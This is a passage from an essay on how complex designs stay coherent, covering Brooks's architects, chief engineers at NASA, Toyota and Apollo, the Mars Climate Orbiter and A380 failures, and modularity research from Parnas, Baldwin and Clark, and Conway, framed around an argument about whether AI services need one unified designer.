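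Others objected that a whole team will have more good ideas than a few architects. Brooks agreed, and said that a fresh concept often comes from an implementer or a user. Anyone could propose one at the weekly meetings, but he would still reject good ideas that did not fit. His argument therefore allows ideas to come from anyone, as long as somebody has the power to refuse them.

Brooks considered the control program manager's worry about 150 idle people an illusion. One solution is to hire the implementers only when the specifications are complete, as builders do. If time is short, the work can overlap, because implementers can start on module boundaries, algorithms and tools once they have a rough idea of what the system will do and firm limits on its memory and speed. Brooks added that, in his experience, a coherent system goes together faster and takes less time to test, but he gave no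 figures. Implementers who start from rough assumptions will sometimes have to redo work after the architects decide.

### The second-system effect

Brooks thought the implementers were right about one danger, that architects who don't have to build a system may specify too much. He believed an architect is most likely to do this on his second system. On his first, he knows he is inexperienced, so he works with restraint and saves attractive extras for next time. Finishing it gives him confidence, and he puts all the extras into the second. By the third, he has enough experience to tell which lessons applied only to one system.

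Brooks gave the IBM 709 as an example. It succeeded the 704, a clean and successful computer, and had so many operations that people regularly used only about half of them. OS/360, the second operating system for most of its designers, permanently reserved 26 bytes of scarce memory for handling 31 December correctly in leap years, which the operator could have done by hand.

OS/360's designers also refined techniques that the system no longer needed. They built an excellent tool for overlays, which let a large program run in a small memory by loading its pieces in turn, in an arrangement chosen beforehand. But OS/360 was designed to allocate memory while programs ran, so the tool was already obsolete.

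To keep an architect from adding too much, Brooks advised setting limits in advance on the bytes of memory and microseconds per run that each small function could use. He also advised the project manager to insist on a senior architect who had already built at least two systems. These are sensible precautions, but an architect whose decisions nobody can overrule could ignore the limits, and the excess would then affect the entire product.

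The second-system effect also complicates the evidence from OS/360. Brooks attributed its flaws both to too many people writing the specifications and to designers building their second system, and he had no way to tell how much each contributed. He counted IBM's Stretch computer as a great success for separating architecture from implementation. But he also described Stretch as an outlet for its designers' pent-up ideas, and thought tighter constraints would have improved its architecture. The separation may help make a design coherent without making it restrained.

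### Reims cathedral

Brooks introduced conceptual integrity by comparing cathedrals. Most in Europe mix styles, because later builders wanted to improve on earlier work. Reims has one style throughout, which *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design* credits to eight generations of builders who each gave up some of their own ideas. The guidebook Brooks quoted attributes the general plan to Jean d'Orbais and reports that his successors respected its essential elements.

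No one person can have been in charge of Reims for eight generations. The later builders could not consult Jean d'Orbais, but they had the plan and the parts of the church already standing, and they were willing to follow them. The other cathedrals presumably began with a plan too, but their later builders departed from it. So in Brooks's own comparison, Reims seems to differ because its later builders deferred to the original design, which makes it better evidence that a design needs one plan than that it needs one mind.

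Brooks could fairly reply that the plan did come from one mind, and that he only required the design to "proceed from" one. But the argument about AI depends on the stronger claim that one mind, or a few, must hold the whole design. The guidebook gives that claim some support too, because it praises the builders for having understood and assimilated their predecessors' achievements. A general plan does not settle every detail, so someone in each generation probably had to understand it well enough to work out the rest. One mind at a time may therefore have held the whole design.

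A guidebook is weak evidence for any of this. It says that Jean d'Orbais "undoubtedly" conceived the plan, which suggests an inference, and it calls the builders' respect for the plan only one of the reasons for the building's unity. Reims was also an easy case in some ways, because a mason could copy the finished part of the church, whereas the programmers of a new operating system have nothing to copy at first. Brooks's later book has a painting of Salisbury Cathedral on its cover and a note that, apart from St Paul's, it is the only English cathedral whose whole interior followed the design of one man, or one pair, without a break in construction. Salisbury can't show whether the designers or the plan mattered more, because the two were present together for much longer than at Reims.

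### Brooks in 1995 and 2010

*Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month* (1995), which Brooks wrote for the anniversary edition of his book, lists the book's claims without the supporting arguments. In the preface, Brooks said he was struck by how few of these claims researchers had tested in 20 years, and he hoped others would prove or disprove them. He also warned that his newer opinions rested on less practical experience, because he had been working at a university on small projects.

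In another new chapter of the edition, Brooks wrote that he was "more convinced than ever" that conceptual integrity was central to quality, and that appointing a system architect was the most important step towards it. He had taught a software laboratory more than 20 times, and had come to insist that even teams of four students choose a manager and a separate architect. He had seen this work well, but he reported no comparison with teams that had no architect.

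Brooks admitted that one person can't do all the architecture for a very large product. He proposed that a master architect divide the system where the interfaces between the parts are smallest and easiest to define exactly, and give each part an architect who reports to him. These architects can divide their own parts in the same way. This is a considerable change from one mind holding the whole design, because the master architect holds only the main concepts and the boundaries and has to trust the others with the details. Brooks did not explain how their many small decisions would stay consistent, though consistency was the best reason for having one mind.

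*Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month* and the chapters around it also extended the second-system effect to mass-market software. Millions of customers ask for hundreds of features, often after the original architect has moved on and left the product to people with less experience of weighing users' needs as a whole. Bloat can therefore come from the lack of a strong architect as well as from an overconfident one.

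*The Design of Design* gives a formula for how much work a design takes when several people share it. Suppose one person would need *l* months to learn what the product is for and *d* months to design it. That person needs *l* + *d* months, but *n* people need at least *nl* + *d* person-months, because each has to learn the same things. If *l* is 2 and *d* is 10, one designer needs 12 months and five designers need at least 20 person-months. The five could finish in four calendar months if they could divide the designing perfectly, which Brooks thought was never possible.

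Brooks accepted that teams had become normal, because modern products need many specialists and companies are in a hurry. He thought collaboration was valuable at the start, when designers are finding out what users need and exploring alternatives, and again in reviews. He gave the example of a shipyard foreman who saw an engineer's design for a storage tank made of about 20 pieces and suggested rolling a single cylinder and cutting it in half. Between those two stages, he argued, the basic concept had to come from one chief designer, supported by a team. He made an exception for pairs, who can exchange ideas quickly and still follow a single line of thought. He thought negotiation among a larger group of equals produced bloated products, because nobody dared to refuse anyone else's suggestion.

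Brooks's examples were mostly famous designers, such as Seymour Cray, who built a leading supercomputer with a team of 35. A list of successes can't show how many lone designers failed, and he acknowledged that some writers think team design has always been the norm. His notes include a study that recorded one designer and a team of three working on the same problem. Gabriela Goldschmidt, who analysed the recordings, found almost no difference in how they completed their work, but with only one of each, the result is weak evidence for either side.

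In the same notes, Eoin Woods disagreed. He had worked in teams that argued about a design and then agreed on it, sometimes with a benign dictator making the final decisions. He reported that these designs stayed coherent because one or two strong concepts won the argument and then determined everything else. If Woods was right, a group can choose one set of design ideas, provided its members then stop arguing for the others.

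## What a chief engineer does to integrate a system

Unlike Brooks's architect, a chief engineer is also responsible for the parts of a system that users never see. On a satellite that photographs the Earth, an architect would decide which pictures scientists can request and how they request them. A chief engineer would also check whether the batteries can keep the camera warm in the Earth's shadow. A satellite's ease of use doesn't determine how long it will keep working.

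Sillitto, Martin and colleagues (2019) wrote *Systems Engineering and System Definitions* for the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's main professional society. It defines a system as an arrangement of parts that "together exhibit behavior or meaning that the individual constituents do not". The engineer's goal is to select, adjust and arrange the parts so that the whole has the properties people want. How steadily a satellite points, for example, depends on its structure, motors, sensors and software together, so nobody can determine this by examining one of them. The paper does not require one person to do this work, and it allows for systems that behave as required through "influence and self-organization" instead of direction from the top.

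In NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, a lead systems engineer balances the disciplines so that none of them dominates the design. A separate engineer holds what NASA calls technical authority. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, this authority comes from the agency's Chief Engineer, and the engineering managers of the local NASA centre sign the holder's performance appraisal. The holder can therefore object to a project manager's shortcut without depending on that manager for her next rating. Brooks's architecture manager on OS/360 had no such protection when Brooks overruled him to save time.

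### Flowing requirements down

Engineers start from what the whole system must achieve and work down to what each part must do. Suppose scientists need a satellite that can see objects one metre across. Imperfect optics, vibration and drift in the satellite's pointing all blur the picture. If these errors are independent, the total blur is the square root of the sum of their squares. The chief engineer could limit the optics team to 0.6 metres of blur, the vibration team to 0.6 and the pointing team to 0.5, because √(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.5²) is about 0.98.

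If the structure team can only get vibration down to 0.8 metres, the total rises to about 1.12 metres and the pictures are too blurred, even though the other two teams have done what they promised. The chief engineer can send the structure team back to try again, or ask whether the optics team could manage 0.33 metres, which would just make up for the extra vibration. To choose, she must compare the cost of a stiffer structure with that of a better lens, and each team knows only its own cost.

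Engineers following NASA's handbook also trace every requirement upwards and downwards. This helps them find requirements that waste money because they serve no need, and needs that nobody will build anything for because they have no requirement. If the company in the refund example had done this, it would have found that nobody had agreed on a number of days for "the customer can get her money back".

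### Controlling interfaces

When two teams build parts that connect, they usually write and sign an interface control document. For a satellite's camera and body, it might give the positions of the bolt holes, the supply voltage, the maximum heat flow between the two parts, and the format and units of the data. After signing, neither team may change the document alone. A team that wants a change takes it to a board, which asks the other teams how the change would affect them.

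Vipavetz and colleagues describe the job as identifying, defining, controlling and verifying interfaces. A signed document defines an interface, but somebody still has to check that both teams built what they agreed to. Slides from INCOSE (2016) recommend putting interface requirements in the requirements documents instead of the interface control documents. This is sensible because a team has to show that it has met its requirements, but may never reopen a separate document after signing it.

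The chief engineer can also reduce the number of agreements. Ten parts could need 45 agreements, one for each pair, but they need just ten if each part connects only to a common frame that supplies power and data.

### Dividing up the mass

A rocket can lift only so much, so every satellite project has a mass budget. Karpati, Hyde and colleagues, in *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering*, report that cancelled satellite programmes have almost always exceeded their mass limits. Suppose the limit is 365 kg without fuel, and each of four teams has a plain design and a better one:

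| Team | Plain design (kg) | Better design (kg) | What the extra mass buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 80 | 100 | Sharper pictures |
| Structure | 100 | 120 | Less vibration |
| Power | 70 | 85 | Three more years in service |
| Radio | 30 | 40 | Twice the data rate |
| Total | 280 | 345 | |

Each team would choose its better design and could defend the choice. Designs tend to get heavier as engineers work out the details, so each team adds a 10% allowance for growth. With the allowance, the plain designs total 308 kg and the better ones 379.5 kg, which is 14.5 kg over the limit.

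The project also needs a margin for surprises. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) defines it as the mass limit minus the predicted mass, including the growth allowance, divided by the mass without the allowance. The margin should be more than 10% when the project reviews its preliminary design. With four plain designs, it is (365 − 308) ÷ 280, or about 20%. With one better design, it is between 11.7% and 15.9%, depending on the team. With even the two lightest improvements, power and radio, it falls to 9.7%, so the satellite can have only one of the four improvements.

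Someone has to choose which parts of a system to improve. A better camera would give a satellite sharper pictures, but sharper pictures contain more data, and many of them might never reach the ground over the plain radio. The camera team may not know how much the radio can send, and the radio team has no particular reason to care how sharp the pictures are. A chief engineer who knows both might choose a better radio, or ask the scientists whether they would rather have a few sharp pictures or three more years of ordinary ones.

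Karpati and colleagues point out that a heavier part can also make other parts heavier. Suppose every extra kilogram requires 0.2 kg of additional structure and power supply, which in turn needs support. Each original kilogram then adds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 kg, in total, so a camera that gains 20 kg adds 25 kg to the satellite. If each kilogram requires 0.5 kg of support, the same camera adds 40 kg, and at 1 kg or more, the growth never stops. Karpati and colleagues recommend margins partly because spare mass in one subsystem can offset growth in another and stop the cycle.

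Goddard keeps the margin for surprises small by pooling it across the whole mission. Suppose each of the four teams has a 20% chance of needing another 15 kg. Separate reserves would total 60 kg. A shared 30 kg would be enough unless three or more teams needed the extra mass, which has a probability of about 2.7%. That figure assumes the surprises are independent, but Karpati and colleagues found that growth in one subsystem often causes growth in others. Somebody also has to decide which team gets the shared mass, which is one reason projects have a mass control board.

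Hidden reserves are a common problem. Goddard's heat engineers had to leave at least 5 °C between predicted temperatures and the limits for each component, but their predictions already assumed that the worst sunlight, ageing and power use would all occur together. Karpati and colleagues describe a comparison with 209 temperature sensors on seven missions, in which the average reading was 16 °C cooler than the prediction for the worst hot case. The larger radiators and heaters that resulted used mass and power that other teams might have needed. An engineer responsible only for keeping her own parts from overheating has good reason to be this cautious, so somebody else has to ask whether the satellite can spare the mass and power.

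### Testing the whole

Goddard's rules call for a test of the complete system in its final flight configuration, from the instrument's sensor through the spacecraft to the ground station. The centre also wants projects to "test as you fly", but accepts that nobody can fully reproduce space on Earth. When test conditions have to differ from flight conditions, engineers are supposed to identify the difference and deal with the risk.

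Testing the parts separately is not enough. Suppose a sensor reports clockwise rotation as positive, but the team programming the thrusters assumes positive means anticlockwise. Each part works on its own, but together they make the satellite turn faster when it should slow down. Goddard therefore asks engineers to test these control loops from end to end, and recommends having an independent observer present because the signs are easy to confuse.

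Engineers can't test parts until they exist, and by then a mistake may be expensive to fix. They use requirements, interface documents and budgets to try to settle conflicts before the parts are built.

### Integration by an office or a firm

Sometimes a firm, rather than one person, does the chief engineer's job. In 1954, the US Air Force began a crash programme to build Atlas, its first intercontinental ballistic missile. It hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, for systems engineering and technical direction, instead of giving overall control to Convair, the aircraft company developing the missile. The Air Force barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making the hardware so that it would have no products of its own to favour. Other contractors complained that the firm was gaining an inside view of their business. In 1960, after pressure from Congress, the Air Force helped set up the non-profit Aerospace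 Corporation to do this kind of work.

The Apollo programme divided the job further. One NASA centre managed the spacecraft, another the rocket, and a third the launch. The programme office in Washington oversaw all the work with help from Bellcomm, a company AT&T created for the purpose. Panels with members from several centres worked out the interfaces between rocket and spacecraft.

Even so, one person settled many conflicts. George Low, who managed the spacecraft in Houston, chaired a board that reviewed every proposed change to it. By Low's account, the board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. Its members included engineers, an astronaut and the contractors' managers. Low could not have known everything about the spacecraft, so he needed them to tell him what each change would affect. They argued hard, and Low then settled the argument,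 usually on the spot and in front of the people who disagreed with him.

Apollo is some evidence against the idea that one person must understand the whole design to integrate a system. It depended on a great many people who each understood part of it, on written interfaces, and on a clear way to settle disputes. But it had a very large budget, so it can't show whether a single chief engineer would have done as well for less.

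### Heavyweight product managers

The best comparative evidence on strong integrators comes from the car industry. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) examined how carmakers develop new models. *Product Development Performance* (Clark and Fujimoto, 1991), a book, gave fuller results from 29 projects at 20 companies (eight Japanese, three American and nine European).

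Product managers at car companies can be lightweight or heavyweight. A lightweight manager keeps the schedule and passes information between departments, but has little say in the design. The architects on OS/360, who were supposed to coordinate what 150 implementers wrote, had roughly that role. A heavyweight manager is senior, works directly with the engineers, and is responsible for both the idea of the car and getting it made.

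A heavyweight manager thus does much of both the architect's and the chief engineer's jobs. Clark and Fujimoto wanted cars to have internal integrity, meaning that the parts fit and work well together, and external integrity, meaning that the car meets its customers' expectations. A car with a quiet engine but a badly sealed body would lack internal integrity, because wind noise would spoil the quiet. A fast, stiff sports car sold to families would lack external integrity.

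The researchers measured each project's engineering hours and its lead time, from the start of concept work to the first sale. After adjusting for differences between the cars, they found that an average Japanese project took about 46 months and 1.7 million engineering hours, while American and European projects took about 60 months and 3 million hours. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, the best firms used heavyweight management and excelled in time, cost and quality.

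For quality, Clark and Fujimoto built an index out of 100 from several measures, including customers' and experts' judgements. Lecture notes from the University of Tokyo reproduce the scores of 22 organisations, which give these averages and ranges:

| Group | Organisations | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 8 | 58 | 23–100 |
| American | 5 | 41 | 14–75 |
| European, mass market | 5 | 41 | 30–55 |
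| European, luxury | 4 | 84 | 70–100 |

Two Japanese organisations had the top quality score of 100, while two others scored 23 and 25. Speed and low cost were typical of Japanese firms in this period, but high quality was not, so quality probably depended on something that varied among those firms. Heavyweight management is a plausible explanation. The luxury makers' high scores suggest that there were other ways to achieve quality, such as long experience with the same kind of customer.

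This is only a correlation in a small sample. Firms with heavyweight managers also tended to differ in other ways. Japanese projects overlapped their stages more, used about half as many long-term participants, and gave each engineer a wider range of work. A follow-up study in the early 1990s found that Western firms had narrowed the gap, but besides strengthening project management, they had changed their dealings with suppliers and overlapped more of the work. A successful company may also find it easier to attract managers whom engineers will follow. Because the researchers judged managers' influence largely from interviews, a manager whose car had done well may have seemed more influential in retrospect.

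The quality index is also an imperfect measure of coherence, since a reliable car can score well without being designed around one set of ideas. In *The Power of Product Integrity*, Clark and Fujimoto argued that successful companies are themselves coherent, above all in "day-to-day work and individual understanding". If so, a strong manager may succeed partly because many other people come to understand the car in the same way.

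### Toyota's chief engineer

Toyota's chief engineer is the best-known example of a heavyweight manager. A columnist for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, compares adopting Toyota's product development without a chief engineer to wanting wheels without axles. The chief engineer writes the concept for a new car, sets its targets, and remains responsible until it is on sale. But most of the engineers who design the parts work for departments such as engines or bodies, and the chief engineer has little formal power over them. He has to persuade them, and usually can because he is an experienced engineer with the support of senior management.

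Ichiro Suzuki, chief engineer of the first Lexus (released in 1989), set the departments targets that seemed to conflict. The car had to be very quiet yet light, and fast yet economical. Left to themselves, the engine department might have chosen a bigger engine for power, and the body department might have added heavier insulation for quiet. Each choice would have made the other department's job harder. Suzuki instead pressed the engine makers for more precise parts, because an engine that vibrates less needs less insulation.

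Toyota also relies on checklists, in which its engineering departments record what has worked in earlier cars, such as which shapes a press can form without tearing the metal. A chief engineer doesn't need to know all these rules, because the body engineers will tell him if his design breaks one. Toyota uses the chief engineer and the checklists together, so we can't tell from its success how well either would work alone.

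Because each chief engineer works for his own car, several cars can end up with slightly different versions of a part they could have shared. By the early 1990s, Toyota had so many models and departments that coordination was becoming difficult. In 1992, it grouped its projects into development centres by type of vehicle. One chief engineer could still integrate a car, but Toyota needed managers above the chief engineers to integrate the range.

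### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 as it arrived at Mars. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin had built it and operated it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California worked out its path.

The spacecraft used flywheels to control its orientation. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar panel kept adding momentum to the wheels, so from time to time the spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove that momentum. Each firing also nudged it off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each nudge and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required metric units, newton-seconds, but the software used pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators counted each nudge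 as less than a quarter of its real size.

According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigators aimed to pass 226 km above Mars. In the final week, their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The spacecraft could probably survive at 80 km, but the estimate with corrected units was 57 km.

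The navigators had warnings for months. File errors kept them from using the data until April 1999, and within a week they saw that something was wrong. They could measure speed only along the line between the spacecraft and the Earth, and most of each nudge was at right angles to it, so the tracking data showed little of the error. They discussed the problem by email instead of using the project's formal reporting system. They did not know that engineers had dropped a plan to flip the spacecraft every day, which would have cancelled the build-up of momentum. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The spacecraft was calculating the nudges in the correct units and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

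Enforcing the interface would almost certainly have caught the mistake, because an engineer could have checked one line of the file against a hand calculation. The specification was correct, but according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers "properly used" it.

A complete test might also have caught the error, but only if the testers had known the right answer in advance. Simply running the two programs together would have produced a path to Mars that looked reasonable. Comparing the file with the spacecraft's own figures would have exposed the error, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end.

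It's less clear that a single mind was necessary. Nobody disagreed about the design, and a chief engineer would probably not have looked inside that file. But she might have connected the navigators' doubts with what the spacecraft engineers knew. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted those engineers about the discrepancy, and two days later they had the answer. Someone whose job was to bring the two groups together might have saved the mission by doing so in April.

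The investigators named weak systems engineering as a contributing cause and urged NASA to appoint a mission systems engineer for the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land that December. NASA lost the lander too, most likely because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. Again, the legs and the software each worked roughly as their makers intended.

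### The wiring of the Airbus A380

Airbus made sections of the A380, the largest passenger airliner ever built, in several European countries and joined them in Toulouse, France. Each aircraft contains about 530 km of wiring, and workers in Hamburg installed much of it in the fuselage sections before shipping them. When the sections reached Toulouse, many of the wire bundles were too short to connect.

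Christian Streiff, who had become head of Airbus in summer 2006, blamed incompatible design software. Engineers in Hamburg used an older version of a program called CATIA than engineers in Toulouse. The two versions did not exchange all the wiring details correctly, so the shared digital model of the aircraft was unreliable. Each airline also wanted its own cabin, with its own lights and screens, so the wiring kept changing. Airbus had planned to deliver 20 to 25 aircraft in 2007 but delivered one. Its parent company, EADS, expected the delays to reduce operating profit by €4.8 billion by 2010.

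The best remedy here was an enforced interface, meaning either one version of the program for every site or a proper check that files stayed intact when moved from one version to the other. Someone above the sites had to impose it, because each site had good reason to keep the tools its engineers knew. The A380 had a programme head all along, so having a person in charge was evidently not enough. No chief engineer could have checked 530 km of wiring herself, but she could have refused to let the work begin until the sites could read each other's drawings.

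The first A380 flew successfully in April 2005, but it was a test aircraft without an airline's full cabin, so the flight did not test most of the wiring that later caused trouble. The wiring fault appeared immediately in final assembly. By then, Airbus had several aircraft in production, and hundreds of workers had to travel from Germany to Toulouse to refit the wiring by hand.

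## Coherence from modules, interfaces and shared rules, without one mind

Premise 2 of the argument for a unified agent is that a design is coherent only if one mind, or a few, understand all of it. Many engineers would disagree, arguing that if the work is divided sensibly, people can make each part without knowing much about the others, and a few written rules can cover what the parts share. The interface documents that satellite teams sign are a small example. If such rules can make a design coherent, and not just make its parts fit together, then four AI services could launch a photo-editing program without anyone overseeing the whole.

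### Hiding decisions inside modules

David Parnas made the classic case for this view in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He wrote that most programmers divided a program by drawing a flowchart and making each step a module, meaning a part for which one person or group is responsible. He thought they should start with a list of the decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and design each module to hide one of those decisions from the other modules, which programmers call information hiding.

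His example was a program that makes a keyword index, in which a reader can look up a title under any of its words. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, turning "The Mythical Man-Month" into "Mythical Man-Month The" and then "Man-Month The Mythical". It then prints all the versions of all the titles in alphabetical order, so someone who remembers only the word "mythical" can find the book under M.

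The flowchart gives five modules. The first reads the titles into memory, the second works out the shifted versions, the third sorts them, the fourth prints them, and a master module runs the other four in order. Each step works directly on the tables that earlier steps left in memory, so all the programmers need to know how those tables are laid out.

Parnas's alternative has a module that only stores the titles. The other modules can ask it for, say, the third character of the second word of title 5, but only its author knows how it keeps the characters. Another module answers the same kind of question about the shifted titles, and the sorting module can be asked which one comes tenth. Parnas then considered five decisions that somebody might want to change later:

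| Decision to change | Modules affected if each step is a module | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the titles in main memory | All of them | Storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All of them | Storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted titles instead of writing them out | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
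| Sorting everything at once, before printing | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

The division also affects how soon people can work separately. With the flowchart, the groups have to design the tables together before any of them can get far. With information hiding, they only have to agree on the names of the functions and the types of their inputs and outputs.

Parnas offered an argument, not an experiment. A good programmer could write the index program in a week or two, so he asked readers to treat it as if it had the problems of a large system. He had used the second division successfully in student projects, but he reported no measurements and said that his view of it as easier to understand was a subjective judgement. The table is still convincing because anyone can check which modules use which decisions. He also acknowledged that the modules in the second version call one another constantly,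 which could make the program much slower unless a tool copied the routines into the places that used them. Compilers now often do this automatically.

The company in the refund example could have used the same idea by having one service decide the refund policy and calculate how much a customer gets back on a given day. The help desk and the payment system would query that service each time, and the sales page and the terms of sale would print the wording it supplied. The company could then change the refund period from 30 days to 14 without anyone rereading the other four pieces.

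This weakens what seemed to be the best reason for having one mind, that nobody can list all the small decisions in advance, because here nobody has to. The refund service would settle once, for everybody, whether the 14 days include the day of purchase. The company only has to notice at the start that several parts depend on the refund policy.

However, information hiding makes a product consistent only within each topic. The company might have a generous service for refunds and a strict one for free trials. Each would be consistent, but a customer who had learned how the company handles refunds would be surprised by how it ended her trial.

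Parnas's example also concerns only what Brooks called implementation. Both versions of the program print the same index, and Parnas pointed out that they could even be identical once assembled. Someone could accept Parnas's whole argument about modules and still want one architect to decide what the index should look like.

### Design rules

Information hiding still requires some decisions that everyone knows. In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark call these decisions design rules. Designers make them early, and they bind everyone who makes a part. According to *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), designers first find out which parts depend on one another and why. They then remove some of those dependencies by fixing rules for the overall structure, the interfaces and the tests that each part must pass.

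Suppose one team is designing the case of a camera and another its battery. A thicker battery needs a bigger case, and a slimmer case needs a thinner battery, so the teams could spend months revising their designs in response to each other. If someone fixes the size of the battery compartment on the first day, both teams can work independently, but neither can use a better idea that needs a compartment of a different size.

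Baldwin and Clark thought the greatest benefit of modularity was that people could experiment on each part separately. Suppose a product has three modules and each attempt at a module has a 50% chance of being good. If a company designs the product as a single piece and makes two complete attempts, the chance that at least one is good throughout is 1 − (7/8)², or about 23%. If the interfaces are fixed, the company can do the same amount of work and choose the better version of each module, which raises the chance of having three good ones to (3/4)³, or about 42%.

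Three good modules don't always make a good product, as the four refund policies show, but this arithmetic assumes they do. The company could simply pick the best version of each module only if the design rules had already removed every important conflict between them.

Their main example was the computer industry after System/360, which they regarded as the first modular computer. Because IBM had fixed the interfaces, other firms could make disk drives and memory for its machines, and the industry gradually split into specialist firms. Brooks used System/360 as his best evidence for having few architects. Both readings fit the history, since about ten architects wrote the rules, and then thousands of people, many of them outside IBM, worked without consulting the architects or one another.

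### Conway's law

Melvin Conway, an American programmer, argued that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's lines of communication. In 1967 he sent an article on this to the *Harvard Business Review*, which rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it the next year. Brooks cited the article in *The Mythical Man-Month* and named the idea Conway's law.

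Conway reasoned that unless the designers of two parts have agreed on an interface, the parts will work together only by luck. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), he gave the example of a research organisation that assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

He also objected to the accounting practice of treating two people for a year and a hundred people for a week as equal resources. The two groups would have to organise themselves differently, so they would design different systems.

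If Conway was right, a manager can get a modular product by having separate groups that rarely talk. But the law does not imply that the product will be good. The four services that wrote the refund terms had no lines of communication, and their work did not connect, as Conway's law predicts.

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested the law on software by comparing products that did similar jobs but came from two kinds of organisation. The open-source projects, whose code anyone could use and change, had many volunteers scattered across several countries. Most of the commercial products came from small teams that worked in one place for one employer.

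For each product, the researchers recorded which source files called functions in which other files. From this they calculated the propagation cost, the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. They illustrated it with six files, A to F. A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F can therefore reach E, C and A. If each file counts as affecting itself, there are 15 such effects out of a possible 36, so the propagation cost is about 42%.

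| Type of product | Open-source product | Propagation cost | Commercial product | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux (larger version) | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version) | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
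| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open-source product was more modular in all five pairs. If the kind of organisation made no difference, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Gnumeric had a much higher propagation cost than the other open-source products, but it also fits Conway's law, because the researchers found that a few people had done most of the work. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and nine people had made about 90%. In Apache, a web server with a propagation cost below 1%, the busiest contributor had made less than 7%.

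MacCormack and colleagues could not determine why this happens. Programmers who share an office may gradually connect their code because they can easily ask how a colleague's part works. Open-source leaders may deliberately choose modular designs because volunteers will not join a project if they have to understand all of it first. Volunteers may also abandon less modular projects, so that only modular ones grow large enough to study. The sample was small, and the researchers matched products by type and size without checking that the products did exactly the same things.

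The bigger difficulty for premise 2 is that propagation cost measures how tangled the code is, not whether the user meets one set of design ideas. The code behind Gmail's overlapping labels and categories could have a low propagation cost. The study does show that large groups who hardly know one another can produce software whose parts are well separated, and that close-knit teams often don't. The researchers add that the commercial managers they worked with almost always thought their own designs were highly modular.

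### How far organisations copy their products

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of the same idea, which they call the mirroring hypothesis. Fifty of the studies examined whether firms and industries had organisational ties, such as regular communication or a shared employer, where their products had technical dependencies. The two matched closely in 70% of these studies, partly in 22% and not at all in 8%. *Beyond the “Mirroring” Hypothesis*, a study of 100 components at three air-conditioning firms, gives a typical reason for the match. Where the design was stable, firms shared less information with the suppliers of loosely connected components, presumably because there was less to discuss.

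The other large group of studies asked which firms did well. Firms that matched their organisation to the product did well in 21 of 64 studies. But 20 studies described successful firms that matched only partly, because they knew a lot about parts that they paid others to make. These firms were often integrators, responsible for how an entire aircraft or computer works. Colfer and Baldwin quote an earlier description of such firms, which says they "know more than they make".

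In another ten studies, firms did badly because they divided the work too early, thinking the parts were separate when there were dependencies nobody had found yet. In the 1990s, for example, Ford quickly handed the design of whole modules to its suppliers, and this failed. Hyundai spent longer working out how the modules affected one another and seems to be succeeding. Chrysler gave a supplier written specifications for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee, but the supplier misunderstood some of them, and the two firms had to start again. The second time, their engineers held meetings and spoke on the phone every day.

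These results partly support both sides. Interfaces let firms work separately, but usually after someone had learned how the parts interacted, and successful integrators continued to learn about parts they did not make. Colfer and Baldwin warn that their sample may exaggerate this, since researchers like to study successful firms. None of the 20 studies of partial matching described a firm that failed. An integrating firm employs thousands of people, so "knowing more than it makes" does not mean one engineer knows everything.

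The pattern did not hold in 10 of 18 studies of open projects, where volunteers' contacts and responsibilities did not match the structure of the code. This is compatible with the comparison of matched products, because open-source code can be more modular than commercial code even when volunteers work across modules. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that volunteers can coordinate through the code itself. A contributor looks at the current version, changes it and sees what happens, and others can undo the change if it causes damage. AI agents that share a written record can work in a similar way. Many of the open projects also had a small core of developers who worked all over the system and talked to one another often.

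### Who owns the code in Windows

Microsoft's researchers had unusually good data on whether it matters who is responsible for each part of a program. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) examined the 3,404 compiled files, or binaries, in the Windows Vista operating system, which had more than 50 million lines of code written by several thousand engineers.

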